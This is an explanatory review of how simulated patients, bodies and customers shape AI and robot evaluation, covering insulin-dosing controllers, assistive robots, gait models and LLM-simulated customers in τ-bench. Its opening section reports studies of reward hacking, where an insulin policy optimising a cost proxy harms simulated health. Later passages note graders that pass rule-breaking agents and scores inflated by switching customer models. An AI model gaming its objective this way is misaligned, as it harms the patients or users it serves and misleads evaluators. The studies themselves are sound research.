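Patients' finances also differ, and two studies of *reward hacking* make opposite assumptions about them. Reward hacking occurs when a system scores well on the objective it was given (the *proxy*) but badly on what its designers wanted (the *true reward*). Both studies include a simulated patient with type 1 diabetes and examine the conflict between the patient's health and the cost of treatment.

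Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, treat cost as the true reward and health risk as the proxy. Every five minutes their program sees the last four hours of glucose readings and insulin doses and decides how much insulin to give. They trained versions of different sizes to reduce health risk, then judged them by the expected cost of insulin and hospital visits. Their reason is that a poorer patient may choose the cheapest treatment rather than the safest one. (The paper's summary table gives the objective as minimising health risk, which contradicts the text.)

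The larger models reduced the risk of low glucose more than the smaller ones did, but they used more insulin, and Pan and colleagues found that their treatment cost more overall. The study priced an emergency visit for low glucose at $1,350 and a unit of insulin at $0.32. At those rates, one visit costs as much as about 4,200 units of insulin, or roughly 14 weeks' supply for an average adult in the 2013 simulator, so the larger models must have used more than that amount of extra insulin for each visit they prevented.

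*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) reverses the two objectives. Its true reward is a standard measure of health risk, and its proxy prioritises saving money on insulin. The paper defines reward hacking relative to a *base policy*, an ordinary way of doing the task. A proxy is reasonable if it correlates with the true reward under the base policy, and hacking occurs if optimising the proxy leads to a lower true reward than the base policy achieves. For the insulin task, the base policy imitates a conventional insulin controller.

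The base policy scored −72.6 thousand on the health measure, where scores closer to zero are better. A policy trained only on the proxy scored −599.0 thousand, about eight times as bad. One trained directly on health risk scored −43.4 thousand, which shows how much the base policy could be improved.

Laidlaw and colleagues then tried to prevent the hacking by penalising programs that strayed from the base policy. Penalising unusual doses kept the patient from serious harm but did not improve on the base policy, and two versions of this penalty scored −73.4 and −74.8. Many slightly smaller doses, each close to normal, can still push glucose far outside the healthy range. Penalising unusual combinations of glucose history and dose worked much better, with a best score of −47.6, because it kept the program close to situations in which using less insulin still correlated with staying healthy.

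So a program that spends more on insulin to reduce health risk is misaligned in the first study, and a program that saves on insulin at the expense of health is misaligned in the second. The studies do not contradict each other, because they have different patients in mind. Pan and colleagues' patient has to pay for insulin and may be unable to afford the safest treatment. Laidlaw and colleagues' patient wants to be healthy, and someone else worries about the bill. Many real patients would want a compromise, such as

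total = health risk + k × cost,

with a larger k for people who struggle to pay. No measurement of the body can supply k. A developer has to ask patients, or else choose a default for them.

The choice of virtual patient also matters here. Pan and colleagues do not state how many virtual patients they used, and Laidlaw and colleagues describe the task as treating "a simulated patient". The virtual adults in the 2013 version need from 0.27 to 1.19 units of insulin per kilogram a day. For someone weighing 70 kilograms, that costs about $6 to $27 a day at the price Pan and colleagues use. A program could therefore strike an acceptable balance between cost and health for one of these adults and a poor balance for another, even if both cared equally about money.

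## Simulated bodies in assistive robotics

A robot that feeds someone or lifts them out of a chair has to touch them, so its simulated patient needs a body with shape, weight and joints. As with insulin controllers, developers train these robots in simulation because a mistake could injure a real person, for example if a metal arm hit them in the face. The robots also need a lot of practice. In *Assistive Gym*, Erickson, Gangaram and colleagues (2019) gave each robot 50,000 trials of 20 seconds for every task, which would take over 11 days of non-stop contact with a real person. On a computer, most tasks took between 2 and 19 hours.

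A simulated body starts as a set of rigid segments, such as a forearm or a thigh, each with a length and a mass. Joints connect the segments and have limits on how far they can bend and how hard they can push. The body also needs a rule for movement, which may be to hold still or may be a learned policy. The developer has to set each of these, so any of them can contain a default.

### The default people in Assistive Gym

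Assistive Gym is a free simulator with six tasks, including feeding, dressing and washing someone in bed. It has a default man and a default woman, both with 50th-percentile size, weight and joint limits. For each trial, the program picks one of them at random and adds one of three impairments: a tremor of up to 20 degrees, joints with 25% to 100% of normal strength, or joints with 50% to 100% of their normal range. The simulated people therefore have many degrees of impairment but only two sizes, unless a researcher thinks to change the size, which is easy to do.

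The simulated people also have default preferences. The robot's reward penalizes seven things a person might dislike, such as fast movements, spilled food and high pressure on the skin, with the same weights for everybody. Asking people what they want is hard because many people who need such a robot tire quickly. In *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning*, Shankar, Ding and Gao (2026) showed videos of a kitchen robot to 10 adults with partial or complete paralysis. Comparing every pair of settings would have taken 153 comparisons, but participants managed about 41 before a 30-minute limit. Describing their reactions in their own words took about six minutes, and a language model turned the comments into rules for the robot's speed, distance and announcements.

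Erickson and colleagues first trained the robots on people who tried to hold still, then on people who moved. These are the success rates of the best of four robots on each task:

| Task | Person holds still | Person moves |
|---|---|---|
| Itch scratching | 54% | 68% |
| Bed bathing | 24% | 81% |
| Feeding | 88% | 99% |
| Drinking | 72% | 79% |
| Dressing | 26% | 89% |

Letting the simulated people move raised success by 30.4 percentage points on average, but they were unusually good partners. Each had trained with the robot for 50,000 trials, which a real patient will not have done. They learned from the same reward as the robot and could turn an arm to exactly where that robot needed it.

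### Eight real people in virtual reality

A robot trained in simulation can fail with a real person because the simulated body had the wrong size, strength or habits, or because the simulator got the contact forces or sensor readings wrong. In *Assistive VR Gym*, Erickson, Gu and Kemp (2020) largely separated these causes by having eight people in virtual-reality headsets move the simulated body with handheld controllers, while the robot and the physics stayed nearly the same.

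The robots started with policies trained on the default man and woman, who held still, had fixed heights and never bent at the waist. Pilot tests with members of the laboratory went badly, and Erickson and colleagues traced the failures mainly to the heights and the waist. They trained new policies on people whose torso height varied over a range of 20 centimetres and whose waist joints started at angles of up to 10 degrees either way. The table gives average success over four tasks:

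| Robot | Original policy, simulated people | Original policy, real people | New policy, real people |
|---|---|---|---|
| PR2 | 46% | 50% | 55% |
| Jaco | 46% | 16% | 37% |

The default bodies caused the most problems for the Jaco, an arm fixed to the wheelchair or a bedside table. Its success at scratching fell from 48% with simulated people to zero with real ones, and in one trial the arm ended up behind the wheelchair. The PR2, a free-standing robot, did better at feeding and drinking with real people than with simulated ones. Even with the new policies, neither robot succeeded at bathing a real participant, and the Jaco did worse at feeding than before.

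The original and new policies performed about equally well with simulated people, so further tests on simulated people would have given little reason to prefer the new ones.

The physics hardly changed, so the Jaco's failures must have come mostly from differences in the people. It is less clear which difference mattered most, because Erickson and colleagues changed height and waist angle together, and the participants also moved during the trials, unlike the people used in training. Participants practised only with the new policies, which may have given those policies a slight advantage. All eight participants were able-bodied and aged 19 to 24, so even this test left out the people such robots are meant for.

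### Training on a varied population

Varying torso height is a simple form of domain randomisation, but varying how people behave is harder because no single parameter controls it. *Learning Representations that Enable Generalization in Assistive Tasks* (He, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) describes an attempt to train a robot to work out what kind of person it was helping.

In their main task, a robot had to scratch an itch whose position only the simulated person knew. They created a population by training simulated people and robots together, varying the position of the itch and, in the hardest version, the reward's penalty for effort. A higher penalty produced a less active person. They then divided the arms into four areas, trained the robot with people who itched in three of them, and tested it with people who itched in the fourth.

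The robot's program, PALM, looks at the last four steps of the interaction and compresses them into four numbers, z. A second network uses z to predict the person's next movement. This part of the training minimises

‖D(z) − a‖² + c × KL,

where a is the person's actual next movement, D(z) is the predicted one, and KL is a penalty that encourages similar people to have similar values of z. The idea is that if z can predict what someone will do next, it also contains what the robot needs to help them. The robot can keep improving these predictions with a new person just by watching, even if nobody tells it whether it has found the itch.

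The table gives the robot's reward on a normalised scale, where higher is better:

| Training population | People seen in training | New people | New people, after adapting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Itches along a line | 0.75 | 0.48 | 0.51 |
| Itches anywhere on the arms | 0.58 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| Itches anywhere, three activity levels | 0.34 | 0.25 | 0.29 |

PALM generally did better with new people than the alternatives. A network that chose actions directly from the recent history, without z, scored 0.25, 0.40 and 0.16 with new people. But the gap in performance between familiar and new people narrowed in the wider populations mainly because the robot did worse with familiar people. Learning to help more kinds of people was harder, and the robot became worse at helping all of them.

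The new simulated people came from the same procedure as the training population and differed mainly in where they itched. He et al. acknowledged that they had no systematic way to generate simulated people who were both varied and realistic, and they expected PALM to fail with someone who worked against the robot.

### Searching for natural movements that cause failure

A random sample of simulated people may miss the few movements that make a robot dangerous. He, Erickson and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Assistive Robustness Via the Natural-Adversarial Frontier*, searched for those movements directly. Their method, RIGID, trains a simulated person to make the robot fail while still moving naturally. An unrestricted saboteur could break almost any robot by moving in ways no patient would, so the person's objective contains two terms:

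−R − λ × D,

where R is the robot's reward, D measures how far the movements depart from ordinary ones, and λ sets the balance. When λ is zero, the person does anything to ruin the robot's performance. When λ is very large, the person moves almost normally.

He and colleagues trained 54 simulated people for each robot policy, with values of λ between 0.00001 and 10, and plotted how badly the robot did against how natural each simulated person's movements were. The outer edge of this plot shows the worst failure found at each level of naturalness. The area under that edge is the robot's score, and a smaller area means a more robust robot.

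The ordinary robot succeeded nearly every time with the person it had trained with, but the search found many fairly natural movements that made it fail. Eight new users in virtual reality, and one of the researchers trying to break the robot, found no equally natural movements that caused worse failures. The researcher could destabilise one policy by extending an arm, which set the robot spinning.

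He and colleagues also compared four ways of training the robot:

| Training | Area (lower is better) | Success with ordinary movements |
|---|---|---|
| One simulated person | 0.630 | 100% |
| Three simulated people | 0.584 | 83% |
| Varied population, using PALM | 0.668 | 95% |
| One person, plus failures from the search | 0.473 | 100% |

The paper says both existing methods improved robustness, but by its own figures PALM did slightly worse than training on one person. Variety alone therefore did not reliably improve robustness. Adding failures that the search had found to the training worked much better, although the robot trained this way had the advantage of practising on the kind of person the search produces.

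The search's definition of "natural" movement is also based on a default subject. A program learned it from 40 recordings, about 10 minutes in all, of one simulated person with a robot. The movements of someone with a strong tremor might count as unnatural by that measure, and the search would then avoid the movements that a robot for that person must handle. He and colleagues accepted that the measure is only as good as the simulated person and recommended using recordings of real people.

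### Helping someone to stand

Ban, Nagai and colleagues (2026) later did this for a harder task in *Learning Robot Policies for Whole-Body Mobility Assistance via Dynamic Human Motion Generation*, simulating a person who rises from a chair while a robot lifts under the armpits. They recorded six people doing the movements, rewarded the simulated person for moving like them, and added a random code that changes the style of movement from trial to trial. Without the recordings, the simulated people varied more, with joint angles spreading by 0.141 radians instead of 0.091, but their realism score dropped from 0.384 to 0.002.

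Ban and colleagues also varied the person's strength and trained the robot to imitate 957 successful simulated lifts. The robot succeeded in 95.7% of new simulated cases, compared with 90.3% when trained only on people with full strength and 94.0% when trained only on people with a quarter of that strength. These gaps are small compared with the variation between batches of tests, so a default strength did little harm here, and a weak default seems safer than a strong one. Body size is more worrying for a robot that lifts people. The simulated bodies were either the default size or 88% of it, so the robot never practised on anyone larger.

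Ban and colleagues next tested the policy on a real robot, with a manikin for safety. The arms moved upwards but did not reliably reach the height needed for standing. After the policy was tuned on five real demonstrations, lasting less than six and a half minutes in total, the robot helped one able-bodied participant to stand. They give no success rate for the real robot.

This failure has several possible causes, and the experiment cannot separate them. The manikin could not cooperate as the simulated person did, and its body had a different shape. The real cameras were also noisier than the simulated ones, which captured a perfect outline of the person. Tuning on real demonstrations could have corrected for any of these. The improvement from tuning is also hard to measure, because the untuned policy was tested on a manikin and the tuned one on a person. Testing both policies on the same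 manikin would be a fairer comparison, and adding camera noise to the simulator would show how much of the problem came from sensing.

### Walking with a robot

Researchers who simulate walking often start from a generic *musculoskeletal model*, a computer skeleton with standard bones, joints and muscles. The Rajagopal model, published in 2016, is a widely used example. Users scale its segments from the default size to match a particular person. But they cannot tell from body measurements how that person will react to a robot, so the rule that controls the model's movement can still be wrong.

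*A Human-In-The-Loop Simulation Framework...* (Wang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) found this problem. The researchers scaled the skeleton to a healthy 28-year-old man who weighed 95 kilograms and was 1.81 metres tall, drove its joints with simulated motors instead of muscles, and trained it to walk like him. The man and the simulated body then walked with a robot that follows behind the user and holds them in a harness. The robot used either a conventional controller or one that adapts to the user's speed.

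| Condition | Real man's speed (m/s) | Simulated man's speed (m/s) |
|---|---|---|
| No robot | 1.04 | 1.12 |
| Conventional controller | 0.59 | 1.28 |
| Speed-adaptive controller | 0.98 | 1.47 |

The real man slowed down, while the simulated man sped up. Wang and colleagues suggest that the real man shortened his steps to avoid kicking a robot he couldn't see, whereas the simulated man was unaware of it. The real man also leaned forward to pull the robot along. The simulated man had learned to keep up with recordings of normal walking, so he pushed off harder with his ankles when the robot held him back.

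Contact physics probably contributed too. The simulation left out the rubbing of the soft straps, and the robot carried part of the simulated man's weight, which made him easier to accelerate. The study had one participant and no run that changed only the harness or only the behaviour, so its results can't show how much of the error came from each. There is also no single correct reaction to build in, since some patients in the group's earlier trials walked faster because the robot made them feel secure.

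The simulation still showed which controller was better. With the real man, the conventional controller had an average forward error of 4.25 centimetres and the adaptive one 0.37. In simulation the errors were 7.65 and 0.70 centimetres, so the adaptive controller was about 11 times as accurate both times. A simulated person with the wrong habits can evidently be good enough for choosing between two very different controllers, but would be a poor guide to how fast a patient will walk.

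The same research group then improved the harness. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Heuristics*, modelled it as springs and dampers acting in six directions, with 12 settings, and estimated these from five healthy people. They used the average settings for a sixth healthy person and compared how far each joint moved during a stride:

| Joint | Real: alone → with robot | Simulated: alone → with robot |
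|---|---|---|
| Hip | 33.4° → 27.0° | 33.8° → 28.3° |
| Knee | 57.5° → 52.1° | 58.4° → 53.0° |
| Ankle | 16.9° → 19.6° | 12.1° → 11.3° |

The simulated hip and knee stayed within 1.3 degrees of the real ones, but the simulated ankle moved too little even before the robot was attached, so the harness cannot explain the whole error. With the robot attached, the simulated ankle's range shrank while the real ankle's grew. Yang and colleagues attribute the low starting value to how the simulated person keeps balance, which is a fault in the movement rule.

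The good match at the hip and knee is also weaker evidence for the harness model than it looks, because badly wrong contact physics can leave both joints' ranges of motion almost unchanged. When the simulated harness was far too soft, the simulated pelvis swayed sideways more than twice as much as the real one, but the hip still moved through 28.5 degrees and the knee through 50.5, close to the real values.

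Yang and colleagues gave each of the first five people default settings averaged from the other four. The error in position was on average only 6.5% higher than with each person's own best settings. All of them were healthy adults aged 21 to 40, so this doesn't establish that the same averages would suit a frail patient.

### A standard arm inside a measure of recovery

Rehabilitation robots also measure patients. After a stroke, a patient may move a robot's handle towards a series of targets while a program scores how smoothly the hand travels. A heavy or sticky handle makes the movement less smooth, so the same patient can get different scores on different robots. *Robot-Induced Bias in Movement Smoothness Metrics for Rehabilitation* (Regev, Scherbakov and Bamani, 2026) used a simulated arm to estimate this error and correct it.

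The arm's segment lengths and masses come from standard tables, scaled to a person of 75 kilograms and 1.75 metres. Regev and colleagues ran the same planned movement on a simulated robot and on a light, friction-free reference handle. The robot's bias is

Δ = score on the robot − score on the reference handle.

They trained a program to predict Δ from the robot's mechanics and the measured scores, then subtracted the prediction from the score. For a smoothness measure based on jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes, this cut the median error in simulation from 0.77 to 0.10. Both errors are in units of a benchmark derived from how much patients' scores vary between repeated measurements.

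If a clinic used this correction, every patient's score would partly depend on the arm of a simulated 75-kilogram person. The training cases varied strength, arm stiffness and the pattern of movement, but not body size. If arm mass is proportional to body weight, a 50-kilogram patient's arm has two-thirds the mass of the standard arm, so the same handle adds proportionally more to the mass the patient must move. That patient might therefore need a different correction, but nobody has tested how large the difference is, and it could be small.

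How the person moves clearly matters. The simulated stroke patient makes three overlapping movements where the healthy person makes one, but the two are equally strong in the main comparison. The robot's median effect on the jerk score was 0.93 benchmark units for the stroke patient and 1.79 for the healthy person. The score is logarithmic, so the same added jerk changes it less when the movement is already jerky. As a patient's movements become smoother, the robot's effect on the score could therefore grow and hide some of the improvement.

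The simulated patient also responds differently from real patients to a heavy robot. In an earlier experiment, stroke survivors reached a peak speed 1.35 times as high on a light robot as on a heavier one. Regev and colleagues' model predicted a ratio of 0.9 to 1.0 with the same movement plan on both robots. Real patients may plan slower movements when the handle feels heavy, which could explain the difference. The correction cannot account for this, because Regev and colleagues deliberately kept the plan the same on both robots when they calculated the bias.

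## Simulated customers in tests of AI agents

AI agents that handle refunds and flight changes communicate with users only through text, so a test can replace the customer with a second language model. The simulated customer has no body to model, but its behavior still follows patterns in how much information it gives at once, how politely it writes, and how long it continues after the agent makes mistakes.

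### A water bottle, a pet bed and an office chair

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a widely used test of this kind from the company Sierra, has 115 tasks for an online shop and 50 for an airline. In one of the shop tasks, a language model plays Mei Davis, who wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If she can do only one of these things, she wants whichever saves more money, but she wants to hear both amounts. The model's instructions also describe her as "in debt and sad today, but very brief".

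The agent does not see these instructions. It has the shop's written policy and 15 software tools, seven of which can change the shop's database. It has to learn from the conversation what the customer wants, look up the order and the prices, and notice that the policy allows only one return or exchange per delivered order. Returning the bottle saves $54.04 and the exchanges save $41.64, so the agent should return the bottle and make no exchanges.

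When the customer ends the conversation, a program compares the database with the one correct result, here a single return refunded to the right credit card. It also checks that the agent's messages contain both amounts. The score is

r = r_action × r_output,

where each factor is 0 or 1, so an agent that makes the right return but leaves out an amount gets nothing. An agent can also score 1 after breaking a rule, for instance by returning the bottle before the customer has confirmed, because the program does not check for that.

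τ-bench's method needs tasks with exactly one correct outcome. Yao and colleagues therefore kept rewriting the instructions until they found no ambiguity, and ran each shop task at least 40 times with an agent based on GPT-4 Turbo to find the faulty ones. A customer who hadn't decided where the refund should go could lead to several outcomes, so τ-bench has no such customers, and its default customer knows exactly what to ask for.

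Some later benchmarks, including *τ-Emotion-Bench* (2026), vary the customer's mood. Others, such as *T1-Bench* (2026), widen the range of tasks. Both kinds still rely on simulated customers.

### People in four countries

In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) had real people play the customers. They recruited nine groups of about 40 people each, except for one group of 22. Six groups were in the United States, three of Standard American English speakers and three of speakers of African American Vernacular English (AAVE), a variety spoken by many Black Americans. Each set of three was divided by age, and the oldest AAVE group was the one with 22 people. The other three groups were adults under 35 in India, Kenya and Nigeria. Each participant attempted four of 18 shop tasks with an agent based on GPT-4o. Seshadri and colleagues removed names and personality cues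 from the instructions to keep them from influencing how people wrote.

They chose the 18 tasks by difficulty. After running the shop tasks five times with GPT-4o as both agent and customer, they picked three tasks that the agent never got right, three that it got right once, and so on up to three that it got right every time. This gave six levels, with simulated success rates from 0% to 100%. They then calculated

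calibration error = Σ wᵢ × |hᵢ − sᵢ|,

where hᵢ is the agent's success rate with people at level i, sᵢ is its success rate with simulated customers, and wᵢ is the share of human conversations at that level. Because the formula ignores the direction of each gap, an overestimate at one level can't cancel an underestimate at another.

| Customers | Agent's success | Calibration error (points) |
|---|---|---|
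| Simulated by GPT-4o | 50.0% | – |
| US, Standard American English | 50.6% | 11.7 |
| US, AAVE | 39.4% | 20.3 |
| India, under 35 | 46.2% | 18.9 |
| Kenya, under 35 | 43.5% | 15.6 |
| Nigeria, under 35 | 43.7% | 17.6 |

The simulated rate is 50% because of how the researchers picked the tasks. On those tasks, the simulated average was almost right for speakers of Standard American English but more than ten points too high for AAVE speakers. The difference between the two groups remained significant after adjustment for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. It was widest among people aged 55 and over, at 52.1% for Standard American English speakers and 33.4% for AAVE speakers, though one of those groups had only 22 people.

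The cause of the difference is unclear. All the Standard American English speakers were White and all the AAVE speakers were Black, so the study cannot separate dialect from anything else that differs between those groups. The two groups' messages were about equally long and equally polite. But with AAVE speakers, the agent more often took the right action with the wrong details, such as the wrong item (39.0% of tasks, against 25.2% with Standard American English speakers).

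Differences between countries were not statistically significant, and small differences in calibration error also mean little. The measure can't go below zero, so chance pushes it up. Forty people doing four tasks each provide about 27 conversations per level, so even a perfect simulator would show an error of 4 or 5 points. Each American dialect group had over 100 people, so the gap between 11.7 and 20.3 is much harder to explain by chance.

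In a separate test on all 115 shop tasks, Seshadri and colleagues changed only the model that played the customer. The same agent succeeded 67.0% of the time with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer, 67.8% with GPT-4o, 71.3% with Kimi K2 Thinking and 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. A developer could therefore raise an agent's score by nearly nine points just by switching the customer model. The reason for the rise is uncertain, because newer models may have seen τ-bench in their training data.

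The study covers 18 tasks in one shop, three at each level, so one odd task can shift a result. Its agent dates from May 2024. A current agent would probably succeed more often with everyone, but nobody has checked whether the gap between the dialect groups would also shrink.

### The over-cooperative customer

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, from Carnegie Mellon University, is the larger comparison, with 451 people and 31 simulators. It used all 165 τ-bench tasks and a newer agent, GPT-5.2. Three different people, all living in the United States, attempted each task, and the language models played the same customers.

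They scored each model on an index from 0 to 100, which is the plain average of six parts:

- writing style, such as length and politeness
- how much information the customer gives at once
- how the customer asks questions and expresses doubt
- how the customer reacts when things go wrong
- how closely the agent's success rates match those with people (100 minus the calibration error)
- how closely the customer's ratings of the agent match people's ratings

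The first four parts compare how often people and models do particular things. If a habit has the value H among people and M in a model, its score is

100 × 2 × min(M, H) / (M + H).

For example, 29% of people's messages had three words or fewer, compared with 1% of GPT-4o's, so GPT-4o scores about 7 for that habit (100 × 2 × 1 / 30).

The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0, while groups of people compared with one another scored 92.7. DeepSeek's average includes 87.6 for reactions to errors and 45.1 for writing style, so two simulators with the same average can have very different faults.

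The simulated customers' most common fault was being too cooperative. GPT-4o was polite in 49% of its messages, compared with 15% for people. In one task, the customer had to return an air purifier. When asked for a name and postcode, the human participant typed only those, later couldn't identify the order, and took eight turns to finish. GPT-4o explained itself in full sentences and finished in three turns. In an airline task, the agent told GPT-4o that the booking GPT-4o had named was for a different trip. GPT-4o apologised, then asked the agent to add three bags to that booking anyway. The person in the same task bluntly told the agent more than once that it had the wrong reservation.

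With simulated customers like this, the agent succeeded in up to 77.8% of tasks, compared with 63.6% with real people. It succeeded more often with most general-purpose models than with people. The exceptions were four models trained specially to imitate people, with which it did worse. The Carnegie Mellon team attributes the worse results to those models' difficulty following complicated instructions, not to greater realism.

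A simulated customer's odd behaviour does not always distort the result. GPT-4o scored just 31.5 for writing style, but its calibration error was 9.6 points, close to the 8.1 points by which separate groups of people differed from one another. GPT-4o predicted how often this agent would succeed nearly as well as another group of people did.

The simulators were less reliable when they rated the agent. On average, GPT-5.1 rated the agent higher than people did, by 55% of the scale for how human it seemed and by 18% overall. It was slightly stricter than people about whether the agent had finished the task.

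People also disagreed with τ-bench's pass/fail grades. They rated as successful 70.6% of the conversations that τ-bench had failed, and rated as unsuccessful or only partly successful a third of those it had passed. Customers can misjudge success, for example by not noticing that a refund went to the wrong card. Still, τ-bench's grades depend on a program's check of the database, and a more realistic simulated customer would not change that check.

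In both studies, the human comparison also relies on a default subject, someone paid to pursue a stranger's wishes, whereas a real customer returning a kettle knows what they bought and cares about the money. Seshadri and colleagues examined 45 failed conversations of each kind and blamed the customer alone for 62% of the failures with people and 40% of those with simulated customers. Some of the human mistakes may come from misreading the instructions, which real shoppers don't have. The Carnegie Mellon team used GPT-5 to discard conversations in which participants played their role badly, which may have removed some realistic carelessness.

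### Inflated scores and the hardest tasks

The Carnegie Mellon results suggest that simulated customers generally inflate agents' success rates, but Seshadri and colleagues report a more mixed pattern. On tasks where the agent succeeded 60% of the time with simulated customers, it succeeded only 39.0% of the time with Americans. On the hardest tasks, where it never succeeded with simulated customers, it succeeded 30.8% of the time with Americans.

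These findings conflict less than they seem to. Americans averaged 45.2% across the six levels, so the simulated figure of 50% was too high overall in this study too. The calibration error for Americans was 15.1 points. If all levels had equal weight, the gaps total about 91 points regardless of direction (6 × 15.1), and the overestimates exceed the underestimates by about 29 points (6 × 4.8). The overestimates therefore total about 60 points and the underestimates about 31. The hardest level accounts for all of the underestimates, so at the other five levels the simulated customer was too easy or about right.

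The evidence is weakest at the hardest level. Simulated success there was zero, so any error had to be an underestimate. An agent that succeeds at a task 20% of the time will still fail it five times in a row about a third of the time, so choosing tasks with five failures includes some where the agent was just unlucky. Running the simulator again on the same three tasks would show how much of the gap was luck. The Carnegie Mellon team avoided most of this problem by using all its simulators to measure each task's difficulty.

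### Richer personas

The easiest fix is to change the simulated customer's instructions. When Seshadri and colleagues told GPT-4o to use words like "please" and "sorry" sparingly, the calibration error fell by 4.9 points for AAVE speakers and rose by 2.4 for speakers of Standard American English. Giving the customer a typical local name and a home city reduced the error by 7.9 points for Indian participants but raised it by 8.6 for Kenyans.

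It is hard to tell how much of this is due to chance. The researchers sorted the tasks into levels again after each change, and the politeness instruction alone moved 11 of the 18 to a different level. Similar shifts could happen by chance, because if an agent gets a task right half the time, two sets of five runs will put that task at different levels about three times in four.

The Carnegie Mellon team used its findings to write a fuller persona, telling GPT-5 mini to reveal information gradually, push back and get frustrated after errors. On 50 tasks, the share of polite messages fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the 11% for people. But expressions of uncertainty rose from 7% to 13%, compared with 6% for people, and the overall index dropped from 70.9 to 64.6.

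Adding biographical detail can also make simulated people less realistic. *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with about a million personas built using six open models. The simplest had only an age, sex, race and state, sampled from US census data. For the others, a language model added facts such as income and occupation, then personality and political views, or else wrote a free description. The more a model had written, the further the simulated votes in three presidential elections were from the real ones. With free descriptions by Llama 3.1 70B, the Democratic candidate won every state in the simulated 2024 election. The experiment concerned opinions, and a customer's politics may not affect a refund. But an invented biography could also make a simulated customer more patient or articulate than the people it represents,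 and a tester who checked only its age and state would not notice.

MatrAIx is a much larger attempt to represent everyone. Li, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *MatrAIx*, describe 8.3 billion personas, about one for each person alive, with up to 1,290 characteristics each. For the synthetic ones, a program draws the characteristics one at a time, so that each can depend on earlier ones. The chance of a value v is proportional to

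prior(v) × adjustment(v) × allowed(v).

For English proficiency, the prior is how common each level is in the whole population. If the persona's first language is English, the adjustment raises the chance of "native", and the last factor, which is always 0 or 1, is 0 for "none", which rules it out. Sampling this way produces more plausible people than drawing every characteristic separately.

The public version contains about a million personas, 60% of them based on real people's records. More than half of those records are Wikipedia biographies and almost a fifth are answers to a survey of software developers, so they hardly represent typical customers. The synthetic personas were chosen so that the whole set approximates world statistics on age, region, gender and urban or rural residence, but not on other characteristics.

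Even a perfect set of simulated customers would need a language model to play them. In 400 MatrAIx trials, personas played by Claude Opus 4.8 showed the assigned trait, or its opposite where the design called for that, 91.5% of the time, with the same model judging the results. GPT-5.6 Sol reached about 79%, and in 20 attempts it never produced a convincingly long-winded person. When three models played the same set of people looking at a product page, the share who chose a paid plan ranged from 23.2% to 93.9%. MatrAIx recommends checking important results with several models and then with humans, and acknowledges that it hasn't tested whether its personas withhold information, push back or give up as people do.

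### Learning from real conversations

Another approach is to train the simulator on what people wrote. General ability does not replace such training. *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards* (2026) used a language model as the judge and found GPT-5 hardly better at passing for a particular user than a small model without this training.

*ConvApparel* (Meshi and Goldman, 2026) describes a dataset Google built for this purpose, with over 4,000 conversations in which paid participants shopped for clothes. Each participant got either a helpful agent or one designed to misread keywords and search badly, without knowing which. Participants later reported how satisfied or frustrated they had felt at each turn of the conversation.

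With two agents, researchers can train a simulator only on conversations with the helpful one, then see how it reacts to the bad one. A simulator that only followed written instructions stayed polite and patient. A simulator trained on the helpful agent's conversations and one that looked up similar human conversations before each reply both acted more frustrated and rejected more suggestions, as people did. The realism was still incomplete, because a program trained to tell real conversations from simulated ones identified nearly all of the simulated ones. Meshi and Goldman leave open how realistic a simulator has to be to train a good agent.

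### Agents trained on simulated users and tested with people

In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) trained separate copies of one small assistant by reinforcement learning, changing only the simulated user. Some copies talked to a model told to role-play a user. Another talked to the same model after further training on real people's messages to chatbots. The researchers then tested the copies on requests from real users, with language models as judges, and had 283 people chat with some of the assistants and say which they preferred.

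| Simulated user during training | Wins over the original assistant, judged by models | Wins over the original, judged by people |
|---|---|---|
| Role-play | 55.4% | 50.6% |
| Role-play, real opening message | 59.9% | not tested |
| Role-play, with persona | 61.3% | not tested |
| Trained on real messages | 68.4% | 58.1% |

A win rate of 50% means no improvement. Training with the role-playing user raised the assistant's scores with that simulated user but produced no measurable improvement with people. Personas helped in the automated test but closed less than half the gap to the simulator trained on real messages. Increasing model size gave a clear benefit only for the trained simulator, not for the role-playing user.

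The assistants had only 3 billion parameters, far fewer than leading models, and they held open-ended conversations without using tools. The choice of simulator mattered most in creative writing and made no significant difference in mathematics or coding, where the answer is usually right or wrong. Customer service lies in between, because a refund request has a right answer but the agent first has to get the facts from the customer.

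UserLM-8B, one of the four specialised models in the Carnegie Mellon study, also learned from real people's messages to chatbots, but it scored only 62.0 and sometimes introduced itself as the customer service agent. τ-bench requires a simulator to play a particular customer with a particular order, which is a different skill from imitating users in general.

Training on simulated users sometimes transfers to real people. In *Exploratory, Communicative, and Deployable* (2026), a robot's control program could ask a user which object to find. It succeeded in 29 of 50 tasks when Gemini answered and in 27 when a person did, even though the person's replies averaged 4 words and Gemini's 30. The extra words evidently gave the robot little useful information. According to the survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), tests with people also confirmed the gains of agents trained in a system called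 UserRL. In *MIMESIS* (2026), agents trained with a purpose-built simulator did better with nine unfamiliar users than agents trained with GPT-5.5, but all nine users were simulated.

### When the customer changes between the two versions

Developers often want to know which of two agents is better. With human customers, they would assign each person to an agent at random, so that the two groups are alike on average. The comparison seems even easier with simulated users, because the same persona can try both agents.

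*The Illusion of Intervention* (Lin, Yun and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, explains why the persona may change. Suppose a model is told only that it is playing a 30-year-old man, and two health-coaching agents talk to him. One discusses exercise in technical terms, so the model infers that the man is a serious athlete. The other speaks generally, and the model plays someone less active. If the second man reports being more satisfied, the second agent may be better, or the second man may just be easier to please. This is *confounding*, in which a difference between the users gets mixed up with the difference between the agents.

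To detect it, Lin and colleagues ask the simulated user about something the agent could not have changed, such as race or citizenship. They then calculate

drift = ½ × Σ |P₁(z) − P₂(z)|,

where P₁(z) and P₂(z) are the shares giving answer z after talking to each agent. If 40% of the simulated users called themselves conservative after one agent and 55% after the other, and the rest all called themselves liberal, the drift would be 0.15. Small samples produce some drift by chance.

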